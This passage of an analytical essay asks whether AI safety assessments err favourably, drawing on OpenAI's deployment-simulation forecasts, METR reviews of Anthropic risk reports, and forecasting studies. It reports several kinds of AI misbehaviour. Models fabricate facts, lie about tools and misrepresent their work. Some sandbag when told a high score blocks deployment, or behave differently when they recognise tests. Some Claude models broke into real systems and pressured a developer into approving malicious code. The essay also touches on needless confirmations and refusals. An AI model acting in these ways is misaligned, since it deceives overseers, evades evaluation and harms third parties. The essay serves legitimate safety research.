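Developers usually test a model before release on prompts written or chosen to be difficult. These tests show how the model behaves on hard prompts, but not how often ordinary users will encounter bad behavior. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes OpenAI's alternative. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the unreleased model write the next reply. An AI grader checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, and the rate of each kind became the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

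On March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 was released, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts for the model and the statistical tests they planned to run. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. People were already using the model by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

The researchers found two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One had weakened a rival forecasting method. The other was a copying error in the previous model's rate of made-up facts (74 instead of 267.7 per 100,000 replies), which had made their own method, a simulation, look better. After the corrections, the results did not support their main hypothesis that the simulation would beat simply assuming no change from the previous model ($p = 0.66$). The simulation did beat the rival method, which relied on prompts that had made earlier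 models misbehave. The $p$-value for that comparison was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The researchers don't count the last figure as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

### Which way the forecasts erred

Williams and colleagues mostly report errors as symmetric factors, so forecasts of half and double the real rate both count as an error of 2. This doesn't show the direction of an error, but we can recover it from their category table. The rates below are per 100,000 replies, and the last column is the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the measured rate. Negative values are favorable errors, where the forecast was too low.

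| Behavior | Forecast | Measured | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | −3.03 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.26 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 10.6 | 32.1 | −1.11 |
| Fabricating facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | −0.93 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 15.4 | 34.5 | −0.81 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 63.4 | −0.55 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.1 | 5.2 | −0.52 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 7.9 | 12.3 | −0.44 |
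| Hate | 25.1 | 39.0 | −0.44 |
| Other disallowed sexual content | 92.1 | 110.2 | −0.18 |
| Violence | 11.5 | 13.7 | −0.18 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | −0.04 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 0 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 12.0 | 11.4 | +0.05 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 281.2 | 259.1 | +0.08 |
| Mentioning that it is being tested | 2.7 | 2.2 | +0.20 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 22.6 | 17.6 | +0.25 |
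| Concealing uncertainty | 339.0 | 246.8 | +0.32 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 12.1 | 8.3 | +0.38 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.5 | 3.7 | +0.40 |

Twelve forecasts were too low, seven were too high and one was right. The summary figures that follow are a calculation from the table, and the paper doesn't report them. The log ratios average −0.39, which means that the typical forecast was $e^{-0.39} \approx 0.68$ times the measured rate. Their standard deviation is 0.78. The mean squared error splits into squared bias and variance as

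$$0.75 \approx 0.15 + 0.60,$$

so the bias accounts for about a fifth of it.

A 12-to-7 split could easily be chance. The average is harder to dismiss because it is a little over two standard errors below zero, although that calculation treats the 20 categories as independent. The average also doesn't depend entirely on calculator hacking, the category with the largest forecasting error. Without that category, the typical forecast is 0.78 times the measured rate, and bias still accounts for a fifth of the error. The tendency to underestimate looks smaller if common behaviors are given more weight. Summed across all 20 categories, the forecasts come to 1,222 incidents per 100,000 replies and the measured rates to 1,444, a shortfall of 15%.

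A systematic error should recur across releases, and this one seems to. The researchers also made forecasts, after the fact, for nine kinds of disallowed content in two earlier releases. For those nine, the typical forecast was 0.75 times the measured rate for GPT-5.1, 0.70 times for GPT-5.2 and 0.75 times for GPT-5.4. The errors for individual behaviors were less consistent. For example, the forecast for hate was too low for GPT-5.1, too high for GPT-5.2 and too low again for GPT-5.4.

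Across the three releases, a kind of disallowed content became more common in 14 cases, and the forecast was too low in every one. In the 13 cases where it became less common, the forecast was too high eight times, too low four times and right once. The forecasts were therefore most consistently too favorable where the new model was worse than the old one, and those are the cases someone deciding on a release most needs to know about. Part of this pattern comes from sorting cases by outcome, because any imperfect forecast tends to be too low where the outcome was unexpectedly high. But 14 out of 14 is a lot, so the pattern is worth testing on the next release.

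The forecasts were still useful for predicting whether disallowed content would become more or less common. In 13 cases, its real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the older method, based on prompts that had provoked misbehavior, did so in seven.

### The 21-fold miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the measured rate was 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

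A forecast can fail because users have changed what they ask or because the simulated environment differs from the real product. To separate the two causes, the researchers took real conversations with GPT-5.4 and had the same model write the final replies again. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining error had to come from the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from ChatGPT's, and they have since fixed this.

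The explanation is plausible, particularly for a behavior that consists of misusing a tool, but the researchers arrived at it after seeing the miss. Agents that edit files and run commands will be harder to simulate because their behavior depends on what their tools return. In a separate experiment on OpenAI's internal coding traffic, a second model imitated the tools, and a third tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first, the third model mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the second model could consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, and records of past tool calls.

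Simulated conversations are also less reliable for forecasting rare events. A rate of 1.3 per 100,000 amounts to two or three cases in a sample of 200,000, so chance can change such a forecast substantially. A catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. Developers can also audit simulated conversations for entirely new kinds of misbehavior, and the researchers found that such an audit would have caught calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. That result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behavior, which the researchers already knew about when they ran the audit.

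### The same method with public conversations

Only OpenAI has access to its private traffic, so an outsider can't run this simulation. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried it with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users had agreed to publication in exchange for free access to older models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with each of five OpenAI models. The predicted rates were typically within a factor of about three of the real ones, and 95% were within a factor of eleven.

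Prediction errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviors connected with tools and longer tasks, such as misrepresenting completed work, than for the rest, because people rarely used chatbots in these ways in 2023. Hiding the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, raised the average error across the misalignment categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The effect was largest for concealed uncertainty, where a grader benefits most from knowing how sure the model really was.

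Sheahan and Carroll also used a GPT-5.4 judge to compare 15 models from four developers, and they note that it may have scored OpenAI's models too leniently. If so, its errors would make OpenAI's models look better than they are and the other developers' models look worse. They got almost the same ranking with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. Better evidence comes from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models with invented scenarios. Among the 11 models that both methods covered, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

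### Prompts that provoke failure and graders that see too much

If read as a description of everyday use, the results of ordinary safety tests make models look worse behaved than they are, and this error is far larger than the one in the other direction. On prompts that OpenAI had collected because they made earlier models misbehave, GPT-5.4 produced unsafe harassment 21% of the time, compared with 0.06% in real traffic. For graphic violence, the rates were 16.9% and 0.014%, a more than thousandfold difference.

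Nobody at OpenAI reads the results that way. Williams and colleagues turned them into forecasts by fitting a line for each behavior to the results of three earlier models and reading off the expected real-world rate. The forecasts were too low for seven of the nine behaviors and, by the same calculation as before, were typically about 0.4 times the measured rate. One reason is that the prompts provoked no failures in some categories. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers on the extremism prompts, yet it produced extremist content for real users nearly six times as often as its predecessor had. The same test can therefore make a model look worse or better behaved than it is, depending on how people use the result.

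Graders can also count misbehavior that isn't there. In the earlier example of three overseers, false alarms led the even-handed one to reject 26% of outputs when only 10% were bad. The exaggeration grows as misbehavior gets rarer, so even an excellent grader can make a model look worse than it is. If 5 replies in 100,000 are bad, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags one good reply in 10,000, it reports 14.5 per 100,000, nearly three times the true rate. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety documents, but Williams and colleagues don't give the graders' false alarm rates. All of the 5.2 cases per 100,000 in which GPT-5.4 seemed to reinforce delusions or mania could in principle be false alarms, or the grader could have missed most of the real cases.

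Neither mistake would show up in the forecast errors, because the same grader produced both the forecast and the measured rate. If the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both the simulation and real use, the forecast looks accurate even though both numbers are half of what they should be. The comparison tests whether OpenAI can predict its own later measurements, which is useful to know but doesn't establish how the model actually behaves.

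### Tests that models can recognize

To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of the model's behavior and asked whether each came from a test. The copies classified as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of tests, 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. They relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file with a particular name. Most of the real conversations they misclassified involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

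A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned being in an alignment test in 26.8% of the tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Most of the mentions in tests came from one large set about sabotaging a safety evaluation, where the rate was 43.7%. Eight of the 15 sets had no mentions. Researchers also count *metagaming*, a broader category of reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model. It appeared in 61.9% of the tests for scheming, 76.0% of the tests for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring, and 0.12% of real conversations.

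To see what awareness does to the evidence, suppose that an overseer initially gives a 5% chance that a new model has a hidden goal, and that a model without one always passes the tests. If a model with a hidden goal would pass with probability $q$, then after a clean result the chance that this model has one is

$$\frac{0.05\,q}{0.05\,q + 0.95}.$$

With $q = 0.1$ this is about 0.5%, so the tests are very reassuring. If the model recognizes the tests and behaves well in them, so that $q = 0.9$, it is 4.5%, and the overseer has learned almost nothing. An overseer who assumes $q = 0.1$ when it is actually 0.9 underestimates the risk by a factor of almost nine. Even then, the model in this example has a more than 95% chance of being harmless.

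Experiments show that models usually, though not always, behave better when they are aware of being tested. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this awareness affected how often it misbehaved. In the underlying experiments, by Schoen and colleagues (2025), models acted covertly against instructions less often the more aware they were of being tested. An assessment based on tests where awareness has this effect would be too favorable.

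A model can also look worse in a test than it would in real use if it misjudges what the test rewards. It may realize that it is being tested but conclude that the right answer is to follow a dangerous instruction. In one test, o3 was told that too high a score would block its deployment. Over the later stages of training, the share of runs with metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and the share with misaligned actions, such as deliberately answering badly, rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

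Even an improvement can be hard to interpret. In a test that tempts a model to falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same stages, and metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have learned to stop stating its reasoning about the test. OpenAI says it can't yet tell which. Some of this reasoning about tests is a side effect of training. An early part of o3's training was meant only to make it more capable and didn't train it on alignment tests, but during that period the share of alignment tests in which it mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

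The simulated conversations largely avoid the problem of models recognizing tests, since GPT-5.2 mentioned being tested in them about as rarely as in real ones. However, they can only cover situations that users have already created. To test whether a model would sabotage safety research, developers have to invent an opportunity for it to do so, which is the kind of situation that models recognize as a test.

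### Risk reports and their reviewers

A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are. Its conclusions are about events that haven't happened, so nobody can score them the way Williams and colleagues scored their forecasts. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report with access to unpublished evidence and agreed with the conclusion.

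Later reviews were more critical of the reasoning. In March 2026, METR (2026) again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, now for Claude Opus 4.6. But it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more experiments, and thought that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's alignment tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that those tests had missed, which suggested that they could have missed more. It was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. In May, METR (2026) found that a separate argument by Anthropic did not adequately support rating the danger of models automating AI research as "very low".

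Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from an earlier "very low". The earlier rating could still have been accurate, because the new report covered more capable models, including Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also maintained that the evidence could plausibly still support a "very low" rating.

Much of the August argument rests on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning an ability to undermine oversight without Anthropic noticing. The lack of observed sabotage is good evidence that there was none if this claim is true, but very weak evidence otherwise. The report lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

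Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic's monitoring looked weaker to them in examples left out of the public version than in the public evidence, so outsiders got a more favorable picture of the monitoring than the company's own documents supported.

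Anthropic's conclusion could still be right. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned, and that a misaligned model has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe from misalignment is then 0.02%, which is low even though nobody has ruled out misalignment. Developers who put the chance of misalignment at 1% would also conclude that the risk was low, but they would be relying on an underestimate. The mistake would start to matter if a later model, when misaligned, had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk would then be 2%, and the developers would estimate it at 0.1%.

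This check was not fully independent. Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, although the reviewers report that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions.

METR had far more access for its next assessment, but readers saw less of the evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion paper, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had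 found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, parts of which became public, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement may well be correct, but it left out how close the estimate was to two, so readers would have come away more reassured than the people who wrote it.

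Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, thinks disclosure alone wouldn't solve the problem. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks. If Cotra is right, a reviewer can point out gaps in an argument but can't say which way its conclusion errs.

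### What incidents can reveal

Incidents are stronger evidence, because something happened that developers had assessed as unlikely. In the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

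Newer models behaved better in the two organizations' tests, but the organizations disagree about why. Better training could explain the improvement, and so could the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. Better training would suggest that the models also behave better in real use. If they behaved better because they knew they were being evaluated, at least part of the improvement is an error that makes them look better behaved than they are.

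Incidents can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have been online. The search missed some transcripts, and the fourth came to light in August, while Anthropic was assembling material for METR.

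The fourth case occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. When METR was reassured in March by the lack of major incidents with that model, apparently nobody knew about this one. It occurred in a test before the public release, so METR's statement about public use remains true. But it shows that a lack of known incidents is weaker evidence than it seems if nobody has searched thoroughly.

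Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the scan. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious. That is reassuring, but four known cases are a small sample for testing the search. If the search had only a 50% chance of catching each case, it would still find all four one time in sixteen.

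Developers' explanations of an incident can also be too favorable. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recalls that Anthropic, in a letter to Congress, said the break-ins were best understood as a result of the configuration error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this explanation. The error explains how Claude reached real systems, but it doesn't settle why Claude continued in cases where there were signs that the systems were real.

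All these incidents are evidence against favorable beliefs about models, but they don't show that developers are too trusting overall, because overly suspicious assessments rarely lead to incidents. Suppose a developer assesses ten models, releases eight, and withholds two as too dangerous. One of the eight causes harm, which reveals that its assessment was too favorable. If both withheld models were in fact harmless, no one finds out. The public record then contains one favorable error and no unfavorable ones, even though the developer was too suspicious twice and too trusting once. Needless restrictions on a released model are nearly as hard to notice, because unnecessary refusals don't make the news.

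Forecasts like OpenAI's are better evidence of which direction assessments err in, because they can be too optimistic or too pessimistic, and seven of the 20 were too pessimistic. But a forecast can be checked only if the developer releases the model. If OpenAI had held back GPT-5.4 because the predicted rates looked too high, there would have been no real conversations to compare the predictions with.

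## Which way do experts' forecasts about AI err?

Experts have mostly underestimated how quickly AI's test scores would improve. But in 2025, economists, machine learning experts and software developers all overestimated how much AI tools would speed up programming. Forecasts of how models behave are too scarce, and too selectively reported, to show whether experts expect models to be more honest than they are or less.

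Forecasts of test scores are useful for checking whether experts err consistently in one direction, because an actual score nearly always becomes available for comparison. Even if one developer withholds a model, another will almost certainly test its own on a well-known benchmark.

### How outcomes separate bias from scatter

Three forecasting errors are easy to confuse. *Overconfidence* means leaving too little room for error, as when outcomes fall outside someone's 90% ranges much more than 10% of the time. Overconfident forecasts can be too high or too low. *Optimism bias* is a tendency to expect better outcomes than actually occur, and *desirability bias* is a tendency to think an outcome more likely because one wants it.

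Comparing forecasts with outcomes can distinguish these errors. When a forecaster gives a probability distribution for each of many separate questions, each outcome falls at some percentile of its distribution. If the forecaster is well calibrated, those percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100. They cluster at both ends if the forecaster is overconfident, and at one end if the forecaster is biased. Detecting desirability bias also requires knowing what the forecasters hoped for, because biases from opposite hopes can cancel out in a group's average.

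A single accuracy score doesn't show these patterns. Probability forecasts are usually graded with the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the forecast and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster scores 0.81 either for giving 10% to an event that happens or for giving 90% to one that doesn't. Only the average of $p - y$ over many questions shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low, and published comparisons of forecasters often leave it out.

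### Forecasts of test scores

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran early contests of this kind from 2021 to 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. The results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". Machine learning researchers did better in the second year, but superforecasters kept underestimating progress.

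A larger tournament in 2022 had a similar result. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate and other subjects, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that the two groups assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
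| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (July 2025) | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These numbers count more heavily against the forecasters if the four outcomes were independent. In that case, the experts' probabilities imply a chance of about 1 in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' imply about 1 in 32,000. But better language models raised all the scores together. In the extreme case, where one cause drove everything, the chance of all four could be as high as that of the least likely one, 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. Bad luck could therefore explain the experts' error, but it is a strained explanation for the superforecasters'.

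The participants overestimated progress in two green technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. For hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the median forecast of the 2024 cost was $4.50 per kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. The two groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air that year were 0.32 and 0.60 million tonnes, but the actual amount was 0.01 million. Desirability bias might explain these errors, since most people would like green technology to succeed, but testing that would require forecasters who hoped it would fail.

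In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about green technology. Overall, the two groups were about equally accurate on short-run questions. So the experts' better record on AI may reflect a general enthusiasm for their own fields that happened to make their AI forecasts more accurate.

The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, which suggests that much of the individual error was scatter. But the median forecast was no more accurate than extending the current trend. A comparison group of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

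Forecasts for 2025 were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and a best result of 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests simple computer use, the forecast was 60%. Epoch AI called that forecast fairly close, but it later corrected the actual result from 66.3% to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where forecasters expected 62% and the best model reached 82%.

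The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers answers collected from April 20 to May 11, 2026. Panelists forecast what the record *time horizon* would be at the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The public's median forecast was already too low, since a record can only rise, and the new result was 18 minutes short of the experts' median.

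Superforecasters are no longer the more cautious group on this measure. They expected a time horizon of eight hours by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Over the previous nine months, their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 also rose by 0.39 points on a ten-point scale, compared with 0.20 for experts. Someone who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way their own forecasts will move, so a long run of upward revisions would be a sign that the earlier forecasts were too low, but this is only one revision.

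The panel also considered the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. The panel put the chance by 2030 at 20%, according to a news summary by Bazir. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that its AI agents had found, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). This alone doesn't prove the panel wrong, since it had given the event a 20% chance, but it is another case of AI advancing faster than the experts thought likely.

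### The emergent misalignment survey

Forecasts of how models behave are much rarer than forecasts of what they can do. The best-known case concerns *emergent misalignment*, which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) described in *Nature*. They trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't told about. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for example by claiming that AI should enslave humans and by giving malicious advice. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples had requested insecure code for a computer security class.

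In their *Emergent Misalignment* slides, Betley, Tan and colleagues call this finding "a coincidental discovery". For an earlier project, they had asked models trained on insecure code to rate their own alignment with human values, and the models had rated themselves poorly. The researchers then tested whether the models really were misaligned.

Before publishing their results on emergent misalignment, Owain Evans and his colleagues surveyed researchers who did not know the results. Respondents judged how surprising they would find each item on a long list of possible experiments and outcomes, which included the real ones. Evans reported that respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans (quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*). He described it as "a little survey" in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil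 AI personas, and subliminal learning*.

Asking for predictions in advance was wise, because many people claimed afterward that they had expected the result. Even the journal's referees disagreed about whether it was surprising. According to the review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, one called the leap from insecure code to hatred of humans "very surprising". Another was not surprised, because earlier work had shown that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. The team replied that complying with a harmful request is different from volunteering harm unprompted. That seems right, and the skeptical referee was also judging how predictable the result was after learning it.

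The respondents made a favorable error, since the models behaved worse than they expected. But they rated their surprise instead of giving probabilities, so nobody can calculate a bias from their answers. The team also ran the survey after finding a striking result, and would have had little reason to run it if the training had made no difference outside coding.

### Surveys that include unsurprising results

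Data from Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, show how misleading that selection can be. Their benchmark covers 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and sycophancy, and asks whether training a given model on a given dataset would meaningfully increase a given kind of misbehavior. In the test set, it did so about 22% of the time. Now take a forecaster who knows this rate and nothing else, and answers 22% to every question. Where misbehavior increased, the forecast is 78 points too low, and where it didn't, 22 points too high. The average error is

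$$0.22 \times (-78) + 0.78 \times 22 = 0 .$$

This forecaster is unbiased, but anyone who heard only about the cases where training went wrong would conclude that the forecaster was 78 points too trusting.

The forecasters that Chen and colleagues tested were AI models, and they did badly. Given a description of the task and a sample of the training data, frontier models had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol rose to 0.785 when it also received four measurements, including how broadly the data pushed a model toward misbehavior. Its Brier score was still 0.206, which is worse than the 0.172 that a constant forecast of 22% would earn. It could rank the cases but not put sensible probabilities on them. A simple statistical model using the same four measurements reached 0.801 and 0.134. (AUROC and Brier scores don't reveal whether the AI forecasters expected too much misbehavior or too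 little. The outcomes also came from multiple-choice questions, which may not match what models do in open conversation.)

Human experts also struggle to predict ordinary results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language-processing researchers pairs of ideas from published papers and asked which had worked better. Five people judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers shared some intuitions, but these didn't help them predict the results. Individual votes matched the majority 75.1% of the time, while random guessing would produce a 69% match because each person's vote counts toward the majority.

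One of these intuitions may have been a preference for mathematically complex ideas, which often misled the experts on one set of pairs. But Wen and colleagues chose those pairs because the complex idea had failed, so even a sensible preference for complex ideas would have looked like a mistake.

These questions were about performance, so the experts' wrong guesses were neither favorable nor unfavorable to the models. But if specialists guess wrong about half the time on routine comparisons in their own field, their failure to foresee a surprising result such as emergent misalignment is weak evidence that they trust models too much.

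A surprise can also leave people more hopeful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, hadn't foreseen emergent misalignment either but called it "*possibly* the best AI news of 2025 so far". He reasoned that if teaching a model one bad habit makes it bad in general, its good qualities must be linked too.

### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task. The developers expected the tools to cut completion time by 24%, and afterward they believed the tools had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts had predicted even larger reductions than the developers had, with economists forecasting 39% and machine learning experts 38%.

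The trial is better evidence about people's beliefs than about AI tools in general. In a post on how it communicates research, METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust conclusion than the claim that AI slows developers down. It suspected that the claim about slowdown might not be true.

Its follow-up supports that caution. From August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. This time, AI reduced the time those ten needed by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's time.

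METR believes that these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, and some people declined to take part for the same reason. For example, if AI halved the time for half of all tasks and made no difference to the rest, the true saving would be 25%. If developers withheld 40% of the tasks that AI would speed up, the trial would measure a saving of 19%. The trial therefore missed some of AI's successes, which is a different selection effect from the one in publication, where striking failures of AI are favored.

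Nobody has an equally good measurement of whether developers still overestimate the benefit. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents' median estimate was that their speed had changed by a factor of three, equivalent to spending 67% less time on the same work. They estimated a smaller change in the value of their work, by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial. The survey did not measure how long the work took, so we can't tell from it whether the error has grown or shrunk since 2025.

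### Why none of this settles beliefs about honesty

An overseer can overestimate current AI and still underestimate future AI. Suppose a model completes 50% of its tasks, in a field where the success rate rises by 20 percentage points a year. The overseer believes the model completes 60% and expects a rise of 5 points a year. The overseer's estimate is then 10 points too high for the present, 5 points too low for next year and 20 points too low for the year after.

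Benchmark forecasts and the developer trial also concern different things, so a model can set benchmark records and still slow its users down. A benchmark record is the best result any model has achieved, usually on tasks with a clear right answer. The trial measured how much the tools helped on average in ordinary work, including the time developers spent checking and repairing the AI's output.

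Underestimating a model's capabilities can also make it seem safer than it is. Someone who expected 62% on Cybench underestimated the models' hacking skill, and would also underestimate how much damage a model could do if they based that judgment on the forecast. This matters for risk reports such as Anthropic's, since METR's reviewers accepted its "low" rating mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. If forecasters keep underestimating progress, they will expect that reason for a low rating to hold for longer than it does.

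A forecast of a model's test scores doesn't show how honest the model will be. A model that gets better at programming might become more truthful about its failures or better at hiding them. In some cases, experts have been too trusting. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes models that Anthropic had trained for internal testing to answer every request, including harmful ones. The people using these models had not realized that they were somewhat misaligned. But such cases, like the incidents in Anthropic's tests, are easier to discover than cases of needless suspicion.

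To find out whether experts overestimate or underestimate AI honesty, researchers would need forecasts like OpenAI's predictions of misbehavior rates. They would have to fix the questions in advance and report every result, including the unsurprising ones.

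## When does adding more overseers help?

Adding overseers helps when their errors are mostly independent. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the benefit runs out after the first few, and a bias they all share remains however many are added. Language models make many of the same mistakes, so nine AI judges can be worth about as much as two independent ones.

### The effective number of overseers

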